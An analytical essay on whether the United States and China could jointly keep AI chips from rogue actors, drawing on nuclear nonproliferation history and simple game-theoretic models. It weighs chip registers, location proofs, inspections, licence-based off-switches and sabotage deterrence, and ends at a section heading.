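Political scientists have usually explained the NPT either as a grand bargain, in which countries without the bomb gave it up in return for peaceful nuclear technology and a promise of eventual disarmament, or as a cartel, in which the nuclear powers imposed unequal rules on everyone else. Coe and Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, use a game-theoretic model to argue that it had to be both. Most countries comply willingly because they prefer a world with few nuclear powers.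 A few want the bomb regardless, and the superpowers have to coerce them. The superpowers can coerce a few countries but not dozens, so the cartel works only if most countries accept the bargain.

Coercion also requires both superpowers, because if Washington punished a country alone, Moscow could win it over by offering protection. Coe and Vaynman call the arrangement collusion because, as reviewer Elisabeth Roehrlich explains in *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux and Macdonald, 2017), the superpowers reached their understanding in private, sometimes disguised it, and acted at the expense of other countries.

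The United States and the Soviet Union could have worked together to deny others nuclear weapons in the 1950s, according to Coe and Vaynman, but each then hoped to gain by letting selected clients have them. They changed their minds after France and China became much more troublesome allies. The historian Leopoldo Nuti, another reviewer in the forum, doubts that this was the main reason. He thinks the superpowers reached agreement because the Soviet Union had caught up in nuclear strength, which left each side able to destroy the other and eager to stabilise Europe. Moscow had worried about Germany all along. Nuti cites a Soviet diplomat who said that an Indian or Pakistani bomb would cause no serious international tension, whereas a West German one could lead to a third world war.

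The treaty negotiations support Nuti's account of what Moscow wanted, since they centered on West Germany's access to NATO's weapons. But fear of Germany can't explain why Moscow warned Washington in 1977 about a test site in the Kalahari. In Coe and Vaynman's theory, both superpowers have a lasting interest in keeping the number of nuclear powers small, which better explains the warning.

Gheorghe (2019) argues in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* that countries selling reactors and enrichment plants compete for market share, so a buyer can play them off against one another to get better terms, including looser conditions on how it uses the goods. Great powers can restrain this market, but they are less able to do so the more intense their own rivalry is. Gheorghe counts seven countries that got the bomb between 1945 and 1974, when the superpowers were largely unable to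 cooperate, and two between 1975 and 1990. These figures support the theory less than they seem to, because the seven include the two superpowers. Without them, the rate was about one new nuclear power every six years in the first period and one every eight in the second.

For AI, Nuti's account is the most hopeful of the three, since the United States and China can already destroy each other. Coe and Vaynman's account suggests that rivals collude only after they have tried to gain by supplying their friends and regretted it. Gheorghe expects denial to work poorly in a world of several competing great powers. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* warns that competition between the great powers is eroding the nonproliferation regime. Julia Macdonald, a third reviewer in the forum, asks whether China would want to collude with the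 United States as the Soviet Union did, which Coe and Vaynman leave open.

### Two suppliers and a rogue buyer

A small example with illustrative numbers shows what the answer depends on. Two rival countries make AI chips. Each can either sell freely or restrict its sales by checking every buyer and tracking every chip. Selling freely brings a country extra business worth 5 but lets some chips leak to a rogue actor. An attack would do 100 worth of damage to each country. The chance of an attack is 2% if both countries restrict sales, 12% if one sells freely and 14% if both do. The risk rises much more when the first country sells freely than when the second does, because a rogue actor that can already get chips from one country gains little from a second source.

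The table gives one country's expected result, which is its extra business minus its expected loss from an attack.

| | The rival restricts | The rival sells freely |
|---|---|---|
| The country restricts | −2 | −12 |
| The country sells freely | 5 − 12 = −7 | 5 − 14 = −9 |

If the rival restricts sales, the country does better to restrict too, because selling freely would add 10 to its expected loss and earn only 5. If the rival sells freely, the country does better to sell as well, because this adds only 2 to its expected loss and still earns 5. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Both countries prefer mutual restraint, and neither would break a deal it expected the other to keep. But if both are selling freely, neither gains by restricting alone, even though each ends up with −9 instead of −2.

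The two countries therefore need some trust, but not a great deal. A country that restricts gains 5 if its rival restricts too and loses 3 if the rival doesn't, so restricting is worthwhile on average as long as the chance that the rival restricts is above 3/8, or about 38%.

This assumes that neither country minds how the other fares. Rivals do mind, and some of their leaders may take comfort in the other side's misfortunes. Let h be the share of its rival's loss that a country counts as its own gain. Selling freely while the rival restricts adds 10 to the rival's expected loss as well, which the country now values at 10h. Restricting pays only if

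10 − 10h > 5,

which means that h must be below one half. At exactly one half, the two choices come out equal. Above that, a country sells freely even if it is certain that its rival won't. Milder hostility also does damage, because it raises the amount of trust that restraint requires.

| Share of the rival's loss counted as a gain | Value of restricting if the rival restricts | Value of restricting if the rival sells freely | Restricting pays if the chance that the rival restricts is above |
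|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +5 | −3 | 38% |
| 25% | +2.5 | −3.5 | 58% |
| 40% | +1 | −3.8 | 79% |
| 50% | 0 | −4 | No chance is high enough |

Joint denial can survive as long as h is below a breaking point of 1 − g/d, where g is the gain from selling freely and d is the expected loss that doing so adds for each country. An attack ten times as costly would raise d from 10 to 100 and the breaking point from 50% to 95%. Rivals who hate each other can therefore still cooperate against a large enough danger, unless they see their contest as entirely zero-sum. In that case h is 1 and each country treats a shared disaster as a draw, so no danger is large enough to make them cooperate.

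The example and the nuclear record suggest five conditions for joint denial. The weapon's spread must harm both rivals, and together they must control its supply. Denying it to others must not shift the balance between the two rivals. Each must be able to check that the other is keeping the deal, and the targets must not be partners of either rival.

### Would an attack hurt both?

Hendrycks and colleagues say terrorists could use AI to cause a catastrophe in two main ways, by making biological weapons or by launching cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The case for joint denial is much stronger for biological weapons. An engineered pandemic would probably reach both the United States and China wherever it began, and the damage could be so great that even very hostile governments would want to prevent it. Their leaders can recognize this without believing that superintelligence is coming.

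Hackers can choose their victims. A group with a grudge against the United States may leave Chinese power stations alone, and Chinese leaders may expect it to. When harm is this uneven, even very mild hostility can end cooperation. Suppose that in the example China would lose only 60 from an attack, while the United States would still lose 100. Free selling would then add 6 to China's expected loss and bring it a gain of 5, so China would stop restricting sales once it counted a tenth of America's loss as a gain.

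A chip company also books its revenue this year, while an attack may come years later, if at all. A government that gave the later harm half its weight would count a harm of 10 as 5, and would be indifferent between restricting and selling even if it had no wish to hurt its rival. *Working with the Adversary* (McDonnell 2023), a study of three attempts at nuclear cooperation between Washington and Moscow, concludes that such cooperation is more likely to last when leaders look far ahead, don't expect the deal to make either side relatively stronger, and can't easily hide cheating.

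### A second source of chips

If a third country sold chips freely whatever the other two did, the chance of an attack in the example would already be about 12%. Each of the two would then give up 5 by restricting sales, but avoid an expected loss of only 2. Rivals who don't control the supply between them therefore have little reason to restrict sales.

Washington and Moscow had a near monopoly on nuclear fuel until 1977, according to Verdier (2008) in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*. The NPT let a country outside the treaty import nuclear material while accepting inspections only at the plant concerned. The two superpowers closed this loophole by demanding that such customers accept the same full inspections as the treaty's members, so staying out no longer brought any advantage.

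The United States and China might manage something similar with AI chips, because companies in the two countries design nearly all of them. Washington would need help from its partners, above all Taiwan, which makes most of the advanced chips. But the two governments are currently competing for customers. American companies such as Nvidia and AMD have largely dominated the market outside China (Adeli 2026, *Egypt, the Newest Front in the US-China AI Race*), and China's Huawei is trying to enter it.

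In August 2026 a tender document in Cairo showed that Huawei had bid to build AI datacentres for the Egyptian government. It offered 1,408 of its Ascend 950 chips for training AI models and 600 more chips, either Ascend 950s or an older type, for running them. According to Adeli, this would be the first known export of Huawei's most advanced AI chips. The US State Department quickly began assembling a rival offer from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft. Lee (2026) reports in *Xi Came to Cairo. The Big Tech Deal Went to Washington* that China's president, Xi Jinping, visited Egypt in September and agreed with its president to expand cooperation on AI, but that Washington won the main deal.

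Pixel Magazine's *Huawei disputa centros de dados de IA no Egipto e agita Washington* (2026) puts the order's computing power at that of only a few hundred of Nvidia's best chips, and adds that Huawei had spent more than a year failing to find buyers in the Gulf and Southeast Asia. Even so, a tenth of the order would provide more computing power than sixteen H100s, which are enough to run one of the best open-weight models. The sale could therefore matter a great deal if some of the chips went missing, even though it hardly affects the competition between Nvidia and Huawei.

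Malaysia may become Huawei's first big foreign customer for AI chips. Deccan Chronicle's *Malaysia Eyes Huawei Chips for AI Project Despite US Warning* (2026) reports that the government was leaning towards Huawei for a $494 million national AI project, despite strong opposition from the Trump administration. Malaysia had announced no decision by 8 September, according to Wang's *Malaysia weighs Huawei Ascend 910C for MYR2 billion sovereign AI cloud* (2026). Huawei is also considering deploying its AI chips in Latin America, according to Patrick's *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says* (2026).

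Huawei's products still trail Nvidia's best. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) says Huawei's next chip, the Ascend 960, will go on sale in 2027, and that the company is narrowing the gap by making its own memory and linking chips into large clusters. But a rogue actor doesn't need the best chips, so China already matters to joint denial as a supplier.

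This is close to the market that Gheorghe describes. Egypt and Malaysia are lawful customers, and nobody suggests that they would give chips to terrorists. But a country with two eager suppliers can ask each to drop awkward conditions, such as surprise inspections or location checks that report to a foreign government. Washington and Beijing are much more likely to waive these checks for a good customer, because the other side would, than to knowingly sell chips to a terrorist group, which neither is likely to do.

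### What Beijing is preparing to keep at home

A government that promises to restrict exports also has to control its own companies, and Beijing is gaining more legal power to do so. On 16 October 2026 it published a draft that would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to its list of prohibited and restricted exports. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the draft would ban exports of the core technology behind large models trained on sensitive national data, and behind AI agents that serve defence, core government work or key information infrastructure. The draft also lists ways of designing AI chips with stacked components. Companies have had to register some transfers in advance since the day the draft came out, according to EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026).

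The draft would do little to keep AI from rogue actors. The items Global Times describes are models and designs, not finished processors, so the draft wouldn't stop Huawei from shipping chips to Cairo. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the rules would cover a company that deploys a restricted model abroad, but not one that lets foreigners use the model over the internet. They would also exempt technology already public through open-source releases or research papers, and simplify licensing for open-source exports.

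Although these exemptions have good commercial reasons, the draft leaves open the two easiest ways for a terrorist group to get AI: downloading an open-weight model and opening an account with an AI company. The commerce ministry says preventing misuse is one of its aims, but most of the AI entries that Global Times names protect Chinese secrets and know-how, which Beijing would want to do even without a terrorist threat.

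Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reports that officials call the revision routine and say it isn't aimed at any country. Even if that is only diplomatic language, the draft makes it harder for Beijing to reject AI export controls on principle. Any negotiation could then be about which exports to restrict, and to whom.

### Who pays for restraint?

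Stopping South Africa's nuclear test in 1977 did not give Washington or Moscow an advantage over the other. McDonnell recommends looking for subjects like this, where neither side gains much more than the other, and gives nonproliferation as a good example.

AI chips fit this condition badly if the targets extend beyond a few rogue actors. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves expect chips to become a "currency of economic power", because a country with more of them could run more AI workers and outcompete its rivals. Selling chips abroad also gives a country influence over the customers who rely on them. Rules that froze the present market would favour the United States, whose companies already have most of the foreign customers, so Beijing could reasonably see strict controls as a way to keep Huawei out. If selling freely were worth 12 to China in the example instead of 5, China would sell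 even if the United States restricted, because the gain of 12 would exceed the added loss of 10.

Chipmakers lose almost no sales by refusing to supply terrorists, who buy so little, but checking every other customer is expensive. A newcomer may need to offer easier terms than the market leader to win customers, so the same checks would cost Huawei more business than Nvidia. The two governments could reduce this problem by adopting identical rules on the same day. A buyer that disliked inspections would then gain nothing by switching suppliers, just as countries had nothing to gain by staying out of the NPT once its loophole was closed.

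### Chips and fissile material

Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI chips to uranium. The two are alike in one respect, since both are physical goods that only a few suppliers can produce at scale. But commercially they are very different. Power stations usually run on uranium enriched far too weakly for a bomb, so governments can ban trade in bomb-grade uranium without shutting down the nuclear power industry. Chips have no such dividing line, because the same processor can help a hospital read scans and help a terrorist group run a model that designs a pathogen.

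Highly enriched uranium and separated plutonium have few lawful users, mostly governments, laboratories and reactor operators, while AI chips have a vast number, including cloud companies, banks and universities. Anyone found with a few kilograms of plutonium would have to explain why they had it, but someone with sixteen AI chips may just run a small software business. An inspector can treat missing plutonium as an emergency, but would waste most of their time if they did the same for every chip that failed to respond to a message.

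Plutonium stolen today would still be usable in a bomb in fifty years, but AI chips quickly lose their commercial value. If performance per dollar keeps growing by about 49% a year, as Epoch AI estimates, a new chip in five years will do about seven times as much work for the same money. This helps inspectors somewhat, because owners will replace old chips with new ones that could have better tracking, but large numbers of outdated chips will also reach the second-hand market.

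Those outdated chips become more useful to a rogue actor as training methods improve. At Epoch AI's central rate, two years from now ten chips could do training that takes a thousand today. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb is not falling at a comparable rate. A chip register would therefore have to track processors most closely once they are old, when their owners no longer care much about them.

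Commercial demand does give the suppliers something to offer other countries. According to Verdier, the nuclear powers gave countries that were easily satisfied little beyond the treaty and its promise of peaceful technology. They offered security guarantees to more reluctant countries and penalized some that stayed out. The Carnegie Endowment (2017) also stresses that the superpowers had to bargain with other countries as well as each other. Most countries want AI chips far more than they wanted research reactors, so access to chips would be a strong reward for accepting inspections. The reward would be much weaker if Washington and Beijing competed to offer chips without inspections.

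### Checking the other supplier

In the example, a country that counts a quarter of its rival's loss as a gain needs to be about 58% sure that its rival is restricting. Promises alone are unlikely to make it that sure. McDonnell recommends inspections that are intrusive enough to catch cheating in time but don't become a way to spy.

Public sales are fairly easy to see. Washington learned of Huawei's offer to Egypt from a tender document, before Huawei had shipped any chips. American officials could monitor large exports of Chinese chips without entering any factory in China, much as the superpowers monitored third countries' nuclear plants. Beijing could do the same with American exports.

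Small sales through middlemen are much harder to spot. Washington also couldn't easily tell whether Beijing had missed a smuggler or chosen not to look. A government that suspects cheating has reason to stop restricting its own sales, while one that suspects incompetence might offer help. The two sides would need a way to report chips lost to smugglers without treating each report as an admission of cheating.

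Location checks could provide some of the evidence if both sides trusted them. Nvidia's tool covers only Nvidia's chips, so Huawei's would need their own. Each government would also have to trust signed replies from hardware designed by a company in the rival country, which neither would find easy. A neutral agency could run the landmark servers that measure each chip's reply time, but it would still depend on the manufacturers to keep the chips' secret keys safe. Joint checking of exported chips is plausible, but it would work much better for thousands of chips in a known datacentre than for the small numbers that terrorists need.

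### Whose friends are the targets?

Moscow did not criticise India's nuclear test in 1974. Nuti attributes this partly to the Soviet view that a nuclear India could help balance China. Washington tolerated Pakistan's nuclear programme when it wanted help in Afghanistan. Nuti describes nonproliferation as a luxury that the superpowers pursued only when they had no more urgent priorities.

This would be a serious difficulty for a joint list of pariah states. North Korea is China's treaty ally and Iran is its partner, while the United States regards both as enemies. China voted for UN sanctions on both countries' nuclear programmes, but it has enforced those on North Korea unevenly and rejected the return of those on Iran in 2025. The harm from an attack would probably be uneven too, because North Korea would be more likely to use dangerous AI against the United States or its allies than against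 China. In that case, even mild hostility between the two rivals would make restraint unattractive to China.

China's stated principles also make such a list awkward. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 opposes both exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' AI development and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain. Beijing had American chip controls in mind, but the same words could apply to a rule that kept chips from Iran. The initiative also calls on countries to work together to stop terrorists from misusing AI, so Chinese officials could support denying chips to terrorists without contradicting themselves. But a ban on particular governments would probably need the authority of the UN Security Council, where China has a veto.

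Washington and Beijing could most easily agree to deny chips to terrorist groups, but chip controls do the least to stop them. The small states that such controls could hold back include some of China's friends. Coe and Vaynman's theory suggests one reason China might deny chips even to them. The superpowers turned against proliferation when they saw how independent a nuclear-armed ally could become, and Beijing may not want North Korea to have its own powerful AI either. If so, it could refuse to supply the chips without an agreement with Washington, though it would rely on American companies, and everyone else, to keep their chips out of North Korea.

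## Do sabotage threats and joint chip tracking get in each other's way?

If Washington and Beijing agreed on whom to keep AI chips from, they would have to help each other track chips while each prepared to sabotage the other's datacentres. One task would interfere with the other in some ways and help it in a few.

### A register that doubles as a target list

During the Cold War, military planners kept lists of enemy airfields, missile silos and supporting facilities. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) predicts that datacentres that train or run military AI will become plausible targets in the same way. A full chip register would make a list of these targets much easier to compile, because it would give the address of every site and the number of chips there.

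The register would reveal little about the biggest sites, which Scher and colleagues note are hard to hide anyway. It would mainly expose smaller sites, including those to which a developer could move its work after an attack. Most of Amazon's customers in the Gulf recovered because they could move elsewhere. An attacker who knew the locations of the backup sites could strike them at the same time as the original site.

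MAIM partly depends on this exposure, because each side has to be able to find the other's dangerous projects, and a secret datacentre is an obvious way to hide one. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that early tracking of all AI chips by the world powers could make such a datacentre much less likely. But neither side can restrict how the other uses the list of chips, and a list that helps a government stop one reckless project would also help it cripple its rival's whole AI industry at the start of a war.

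Joint denial can avoid most of this conflict, because it doesn't need a shared list of everyone's chips. Washington and Beijing could share records of the chips they sell to countries such as Malaysia and Egypt, and keep records of their own datacentres private. Each would then have to trust the other to guard its chips at home. If that trust isn't enough, they would need ways to verify claims about those chips without revealing their locations.

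### Proving a location without revealing it

The simplest remedy is to report only which country a chip is in. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor, which would monitor the chip and sign statements about it. When a trusted server times the chip's reply to check its location, this processor could delay the reply as long as possible while still proving that the chip is in the right region. For example, a chip in Kuala Lumpur could in theory answer a server in Singapore in 3 milliseconds. If the processor delays the reply to 8 milliseconds, the timing shows only that the chip is within 800 km of the server.

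The chip could also contact the server anonymously, work out its own position and sign a statement that it is in an allowed area. That would catch most smuggling across borders while giving a missile planner almost no information.

*Private Proofs of When and Where* (Girish, Gluch and colleagues, 2026) describes a more ambitious method. A device answers a stream of location challenges that covers every place it might be. It encrypts its answers and adds dummy ones, so that inspectors receive the same pattern of messages wherever it is. It also commits to its encryption key at the start, so that it can't change its answers later. It can then reveal the key to show exactly where it was. Or it can show only that it was inside a certain region, using a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces somebody that a claim is true without revealing anything else. One of the paper's examples is a proof that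 a GPU is in an American datacentre.

This is still theory, and it rests on assumptions that rivals may not accept. Several cheats working together can fake a location if the system uses only ordinary signals, so the main version uses quantum messages and limits the quantum resources that the cheats share. A version with ordinary signals works against a lone cheat, but a smuggler who copied a chip's key could answer from several places at once. Girish and colleagues also assume that inspectors follow the procedure, even if they try to learn more from the messages they receive, but a foreign intelligence service might not follow it.

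Governments could also do without this technology by exchanging encrypted lists of their sites, with each government decrypting whichever entries the other picked. Suppose a country lists 1,000 sites and 5% of the entries are false because the chips have gone elsewhere. If its rival picks 50 entries at random and inspects those sites, it has about a 93% chance of finding at least one false entry, and it learns only 50 addresses. But because datacentres don't move, the rival would know about 40% of the addresses after ten yearly rounds, so encrypting the list would only slow the disclosure of locations.

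Opening entries also doesn't reveal sites that the country left off the list. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests looking for undeclared sites through inspections and whistleblowers, and checking the design of declared datacentres for hidden rooms, as the IAEA does with nuclear plants.

### Checking the work inside

MAIM also requires each side to know what the other's chips are doing, since the same datacentre could run a public chatbot or an intelligence recursion. An inspector who looks closely enough to tell which may see trade secrets or military work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* therefore recommends building AI datacentres away from sensitive military sites. This also suits MAIM, because an attack on an isolated datacentre is less likely to look like an attack on the rival's armed forces.

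Hendrycks and colleagues hope that AI inspectors could read a project's code and commands on site and report only whether it complied with the rules, whereas a human inspector would also remember the details. They call the idea speculative, but researchers have since made progress on simpler checks.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to record the data entering and leaving a group of AI chips, so that an inspector can later compare the record with the work the owner declared. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) found that modern systems for running AI models give the same result, down to the last bit, when the inspector knows the settings that affect it. One of these settings is how many requests the system processes together, which the owner can log with almost no overhead. The inspector can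 then check a past computation and get a pass or fail.

Neither method would find a datacentre that its owner had kept secret. The methods can show that an owner described a datacentre's work honestly, but somebody still has to decide whether that work was dangerous.

That decision is harder to make in private. Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) proved in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* that no method can privately verify every claim that depends on outside judgement or an experiment. In their example, a company wants to prove that its secret drug molecule passes a laboratory test, but a partner who runs the test needs a sample, which reveals the molecule.

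Their proof replaces the laboratory with a huge table of random bits. The company claims that some row contains only zeros but keeps secret which one. Chiesa and colleagues show that a verifier who can't be fooled must sometimes look up the row the company wants to hide. A datacentre inspector could face a similar problem. The inspector may have to show a model's answers to a biologist to find out whether they would help somebody make a pathogen.

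The only solution the proof allows is for the outside expert to sign each answer. The owner of the secret can then prove that the signed answers support its claim without showing them to the inspector. But the expert still sees the questions, and both governments have to trust the same expert. An AI inspector might avoid this if it were a fixed program that both sides had examined, though each would worry that the other had hidden something in it.

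Private checks are better suited to joint denial than to deterrence, because counting chips, or the operations they perform, needs no expert judgement. Such checks could show that 10,000 chips are still in the right country, but they can't easily show that a project isn't a bid for dominance.

### Keeping thieves out while letting rivals in

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* argues that sabotage threats work only if AI projects are secure enough to keep their technology from non-state actors but vulnerable enough for rival countries to see inside and interfere.

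*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), which drew on interviews with 32 experts, sets out the five security levels (SL1 to SL5) usually used to judge a developer's defences. According to *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, a developer at SL1 can stop amateurs, one at SL3 can stop criminal syndicates and disloyal insiders, and one at SL5 can withstand a state that has made it a priority target. SL4 is meant to stop most routine operations by the leading states.

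Hendrycks has recommended SL3 or SL4. SL4 would shut out most ordinary Chinese or American spying, so the rival would have to make a special effort to see what a developer was doing. SL3 would be easier for the rival to get past, but also easier for North Korea.

The gap between what criminals and states can do may soon close. RAND warns that its categories of attacker are points on a continuum. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, expects AI to make attackers with few resources increasingly capable. Suppose AI could carry out, for $1 million, a break-in that only a state can manage today. If the price fell 13-fold a year, the average that Roodman and Bye found for AI capabilities in general, the same break-in would cost about $77,000 after one year and $6,000 after two.

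Defenders can use the same AI to find and repair weaknesses, so attackers won't necessarily gain overall. But this doesn't help a company that leaves a weakness open on purpose.

A state's hacking tools can also be stolen. In 2017 a group of hackers published software stolen from America's National Security Agency, and North Korean hackers used part of it in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals. Hendrycks and colleagues write that a state needs only an undiscovered flaw in an iPhone or in Slack, an office messaging service, to spy on most AI companies. A pariah state that bought or stole knowledge of the same flaw could spy on them too.

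The best answer is probably to separate theft from sabotage. *Securing AI Model Weights* covers preventing theft, not attacks that corrupt a model or knock it offline. A developer could guard its weights as well as possible and still leave its cooling units above ground, where a rival state could hit them. Terrorists might also damage the cooling units, but that wouldn't give them a model.

This separation has limits. A hacker who can corrupt a training run can often copy the model too, so strong protection against theft would also prevent much of the quiet sabotage preferred under MAIM. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes an effort to define a standard that covers physical, insider and supply-chain security as well as hacking. A rival would have few ways to sabotage a developer that met this standard, short of a missile strike.

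Reaching SL5 would be slow and costly, as Hendrycks and colleagues object, but leaving a way in for spies is also risky. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* points out that someone can give away a valuable research idea in a brief conversation or by leaving a screen in view. A rival that spies on a project to see whether it is dangerous may therefore learn ideas that speed up its own.

The two halves of the strategy conflict on security. Agreed inspections would be a much better way than weak defences for a government to let a rival see its AI work, because it can choose what inspectors see and whom it admits.

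### Who broke the training run?

If an American company's largest training run failed, sabotage might not be obvious because, as Hendrycks and colleagues note, the outcome of a training run is hard to predict even without bugs. Engineers might work for weeks before finding malicious code that came through servers in China. It could be Chinese sabotage, but it could also be the work of Russia, which could gain from a quarrel between the United States and China, or of a pariah state that wants their joint chip controls to collapse.

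Suppose that American analysts begin by thinking there is a 70% chance that China did it and a 30% chance that somebody else did. They believe that Chinese hackers would leave such an obvious trail 30% of the time, whereas somebody else, with a reason to frame China, would leave one 60% of the time. The chance that China did it is then

(0.7 × 0.3) / (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.6) = 54%.

The trail to China makes Chinese guilt less likely. But if Beijing had recently threatened to sabotage this project, as MAIM encourages it to do, the analysts would start out 90% sure that China was guilty, and the same trail would only lower that to 82%. A government that openly threatens sabotage becomes the natural suspect and makes itself easier to frame.

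Cold War strategists such as Herman Kahn worried about a similar danger called catalytic war, in which a third country would deliberately start a war between the superpowers, for instance by setting off a nuclear bomb that one would blame on the other. It never happened, partly because so few countries had nuclear weapons. In 1971 Washington and Moscow also promised to notify each other immediately of any unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear explosion.

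Far more groups can hack a company than can build a nuclear bomb, so somebody is much more likely to try this with AI. Each attempt would be less dangerous, though, because a government with a spoiled training run can spend weeks looking for the culprit, while a president who believed that missiles were on the way might have had minutes to decide.

Joint denial depends on identifying saboteurs correctly, even if Hendrycks and Khoja are right that deterrence under MAIM "doesn't depend on attribution". A government that thinks its partner has just sabotaged a project worth billions is unlikely to keep sharing chip records. Rogue actors who wanted to end the chip controls would therefore have a good reason to frame one partner for sabotage.

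A promise like the one of 1971 would help. Each government would tell the other about serious unexplained failures and deny involvement privately before anybody retaliated. The officials who tracked chips together would be well placed to pass on these messages because they would already be in regular contact. Jointly denying computing power to rogue actors could therefore make deterrence safer, if both sides set up the channel before the first incident.

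### Who could switch off whose chips?

Hendrycks and colleagues want to use expiring licences to disable smuggled chips. Petrie and colleagues call such licences the only reliable kind of remote off-switch, because a chip's owner could block a shutdown message. But whoever signs the licences could also refuse to renew a rival's, shutting down the rival's hospitals and banks along with its AI projects.

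*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a way to share control over a chip's rules by requiring approval from k of n parties. Governments could issue licences in the same way. If a licence needs k of n signatures, n − k + 1 refusals are enough to disable the chip. The table shows what this would mean for Washington and Beijing.

| Signatures that a licence needs | Could Washington alone disable China's chips? | Could Beijing alone keep a friendly pariah state's chips running? |
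|---|---|---|
| Either Washington's or Beijing's | No | Yes |
| Both Washington's and Beijing's | Yes | No |
| Any two from Washington, Beijing and a neutral agency | No, the agency would also have to refuse | No, the agency would also have to sign |

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that a licence from any one of several major states could be enough to keep a chip running, so they would all have to agree before disabling anyone's chips. This would stop one great power from disabling another's chips on its own, but it would also let each of them keep its friends' chips running. Adding a neutral agency would solve both problems if the two governments could find one they trusted, which Petrie and colleagues think would be extremely difficult.

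Hendrycks and colleagues mention "joint off-switches" once, as a cooperative form of sabotage, and don't explain how they would work. If both governments had to agree before using a switch, one that was determined to race could refuse. If either could use it alone, each could paralyse the other's economy.

Even so, an off-switch that either side could use has some advantages over a missile, because it kills nobody directly and the government that used it could turn the chips back on. But it might be slow. Petrie and colleagues suggest that chips could need an update about every three months. A chip with a 90-day licence would keep running for 45 days on average after a government decided to stop it. Shorter licences would work faster, but a lost key or a brief quarrel could then do enormous damage.

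Petrie and colleagues would limit the damage by letting small groups of chips work without a licence. This might reassure hospitals, but it would also help a terrorist group with sixteen chips. Petrie and colleagues accept this because they think restricting computing on such a small scale is largely futile.

A government might also secretly find a way around the switch. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* warns that it could then free its own chips and refuse to sign any update that would repair the flaw, while its rival's chips stayed restricted. A simple version of the paper's model shows how much this matters. Suppose that winning the AI race is worth 1.5 times as much as keeping the present balance of power, and that losing or a catastrophe is worth nothing. If the side that breaks the agreement first has a 75% chance of winning, then breaking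 it stops being worthwhile once the risk of catastrophe passes

1 − 1 / (1.5 × 0.75) = 11%.

If a secret way around the switch raised the chance of winning to 90%, the risk of catastrophe would have to exceed 26%. A government that suspected its rival had one would have good reason not to install the switch.

The two governments would do better to use off-switches only on exported chips, and not to deter each other. Chips in the United States or China would need a licence only from that country's government, while chips sold to other countries would need one from both. Neither government could then switch off the other's datacentres, or keep a pariah state's imported chips running without the other's consent. Other buyers would be worse off, because their chips would depend on the goodwill of two governments instead of one.

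Licences could also settle disputes about missing chips. If Beijing reported that smugglers had taken 10,000 chips, Washington might suspect that they had gone to a secret project. Beijing could ease that suspicion by proving that it had issued no licences for them. The proof would be difficult, though. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* notes that a government would probably need evidence from every device that held the signing key. If Beijing could provide that evidence, licences designed to stop smugglers would also help prevent a false alarm between the two countries.

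### Inspections under threat

Hendrycks and colleagues think sabotage threats also help joint denial, because the threats give a rival a reason to admit inspectors. Inspectors who count chips in the great powers' datacentres can also notice when some go missing.

Chip tracking could also make sabotage threats more credible. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* points out that these threats work only if a government can detect and stop a dangerous project before it succeeds. Suppose a secret project needs six months to succeed, and a rival government would need eight to notice it and respond. The threat would be empty unless something shortened that delay, for example chip records that cut it to four months.

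This is the best argument for combining the two, but the inspections would only partly overlap. A government worried about superintelligence would inspect the largest American and Chinese datacentres, while smuggled chips are more likely to be in a reseller's warehouse or a small datacentre in another country. The two tasks could share equipment and methods, such as tamper-evident cameras and signed location replies, more easily than visits.

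It is also unclear whether threats are needed to start joint denial. Washington and Beijing could begin with the chips they export, much as the Cold War superpowers began with other countries' nuclear plants, without threatening each other's datacentres.

Threats could also make tracking worse. A government that fears an attack may let inspectors in, but it may instead scatter its chips among smaller sites and leave some unregistered. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* raises the possibility of an early ban on putting datacentres in bunkers or submarines. This would rule out the most extreme forms of hiding, but it wouldn't stop a government from secretly moving a few thousand chips to an ordinary warehouse. Leaving those chips out of the register would also make it harder for officials to notice if smugglers took some.

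## Can chips be tracked jointly while Washington restricts China's own supply?

Hendrycks and colleagues want China to help keep AI chips from rogue actors, but in their own example of smuggling, a company in Singapore buys chips under a valid licence and then illegally reroutes them to China. The paper's list of hard problems in tracking chips includes reporting suspicious shipments to allies but doesn't mention rivals.

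Hendrycks and colleagues argue that if the United States starts to treat AI chips like fissile material, China may do the same. The nuclear comparison is weak here because Washington is trying to keep the best AI chips from China, whose help it would need to track chips jointly. In the nuclear case, Washington wanted Moscow to guard its plutonium and had no hope of cutting off the supply, since the Soviet Union made its own.

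### Four years of changing rules

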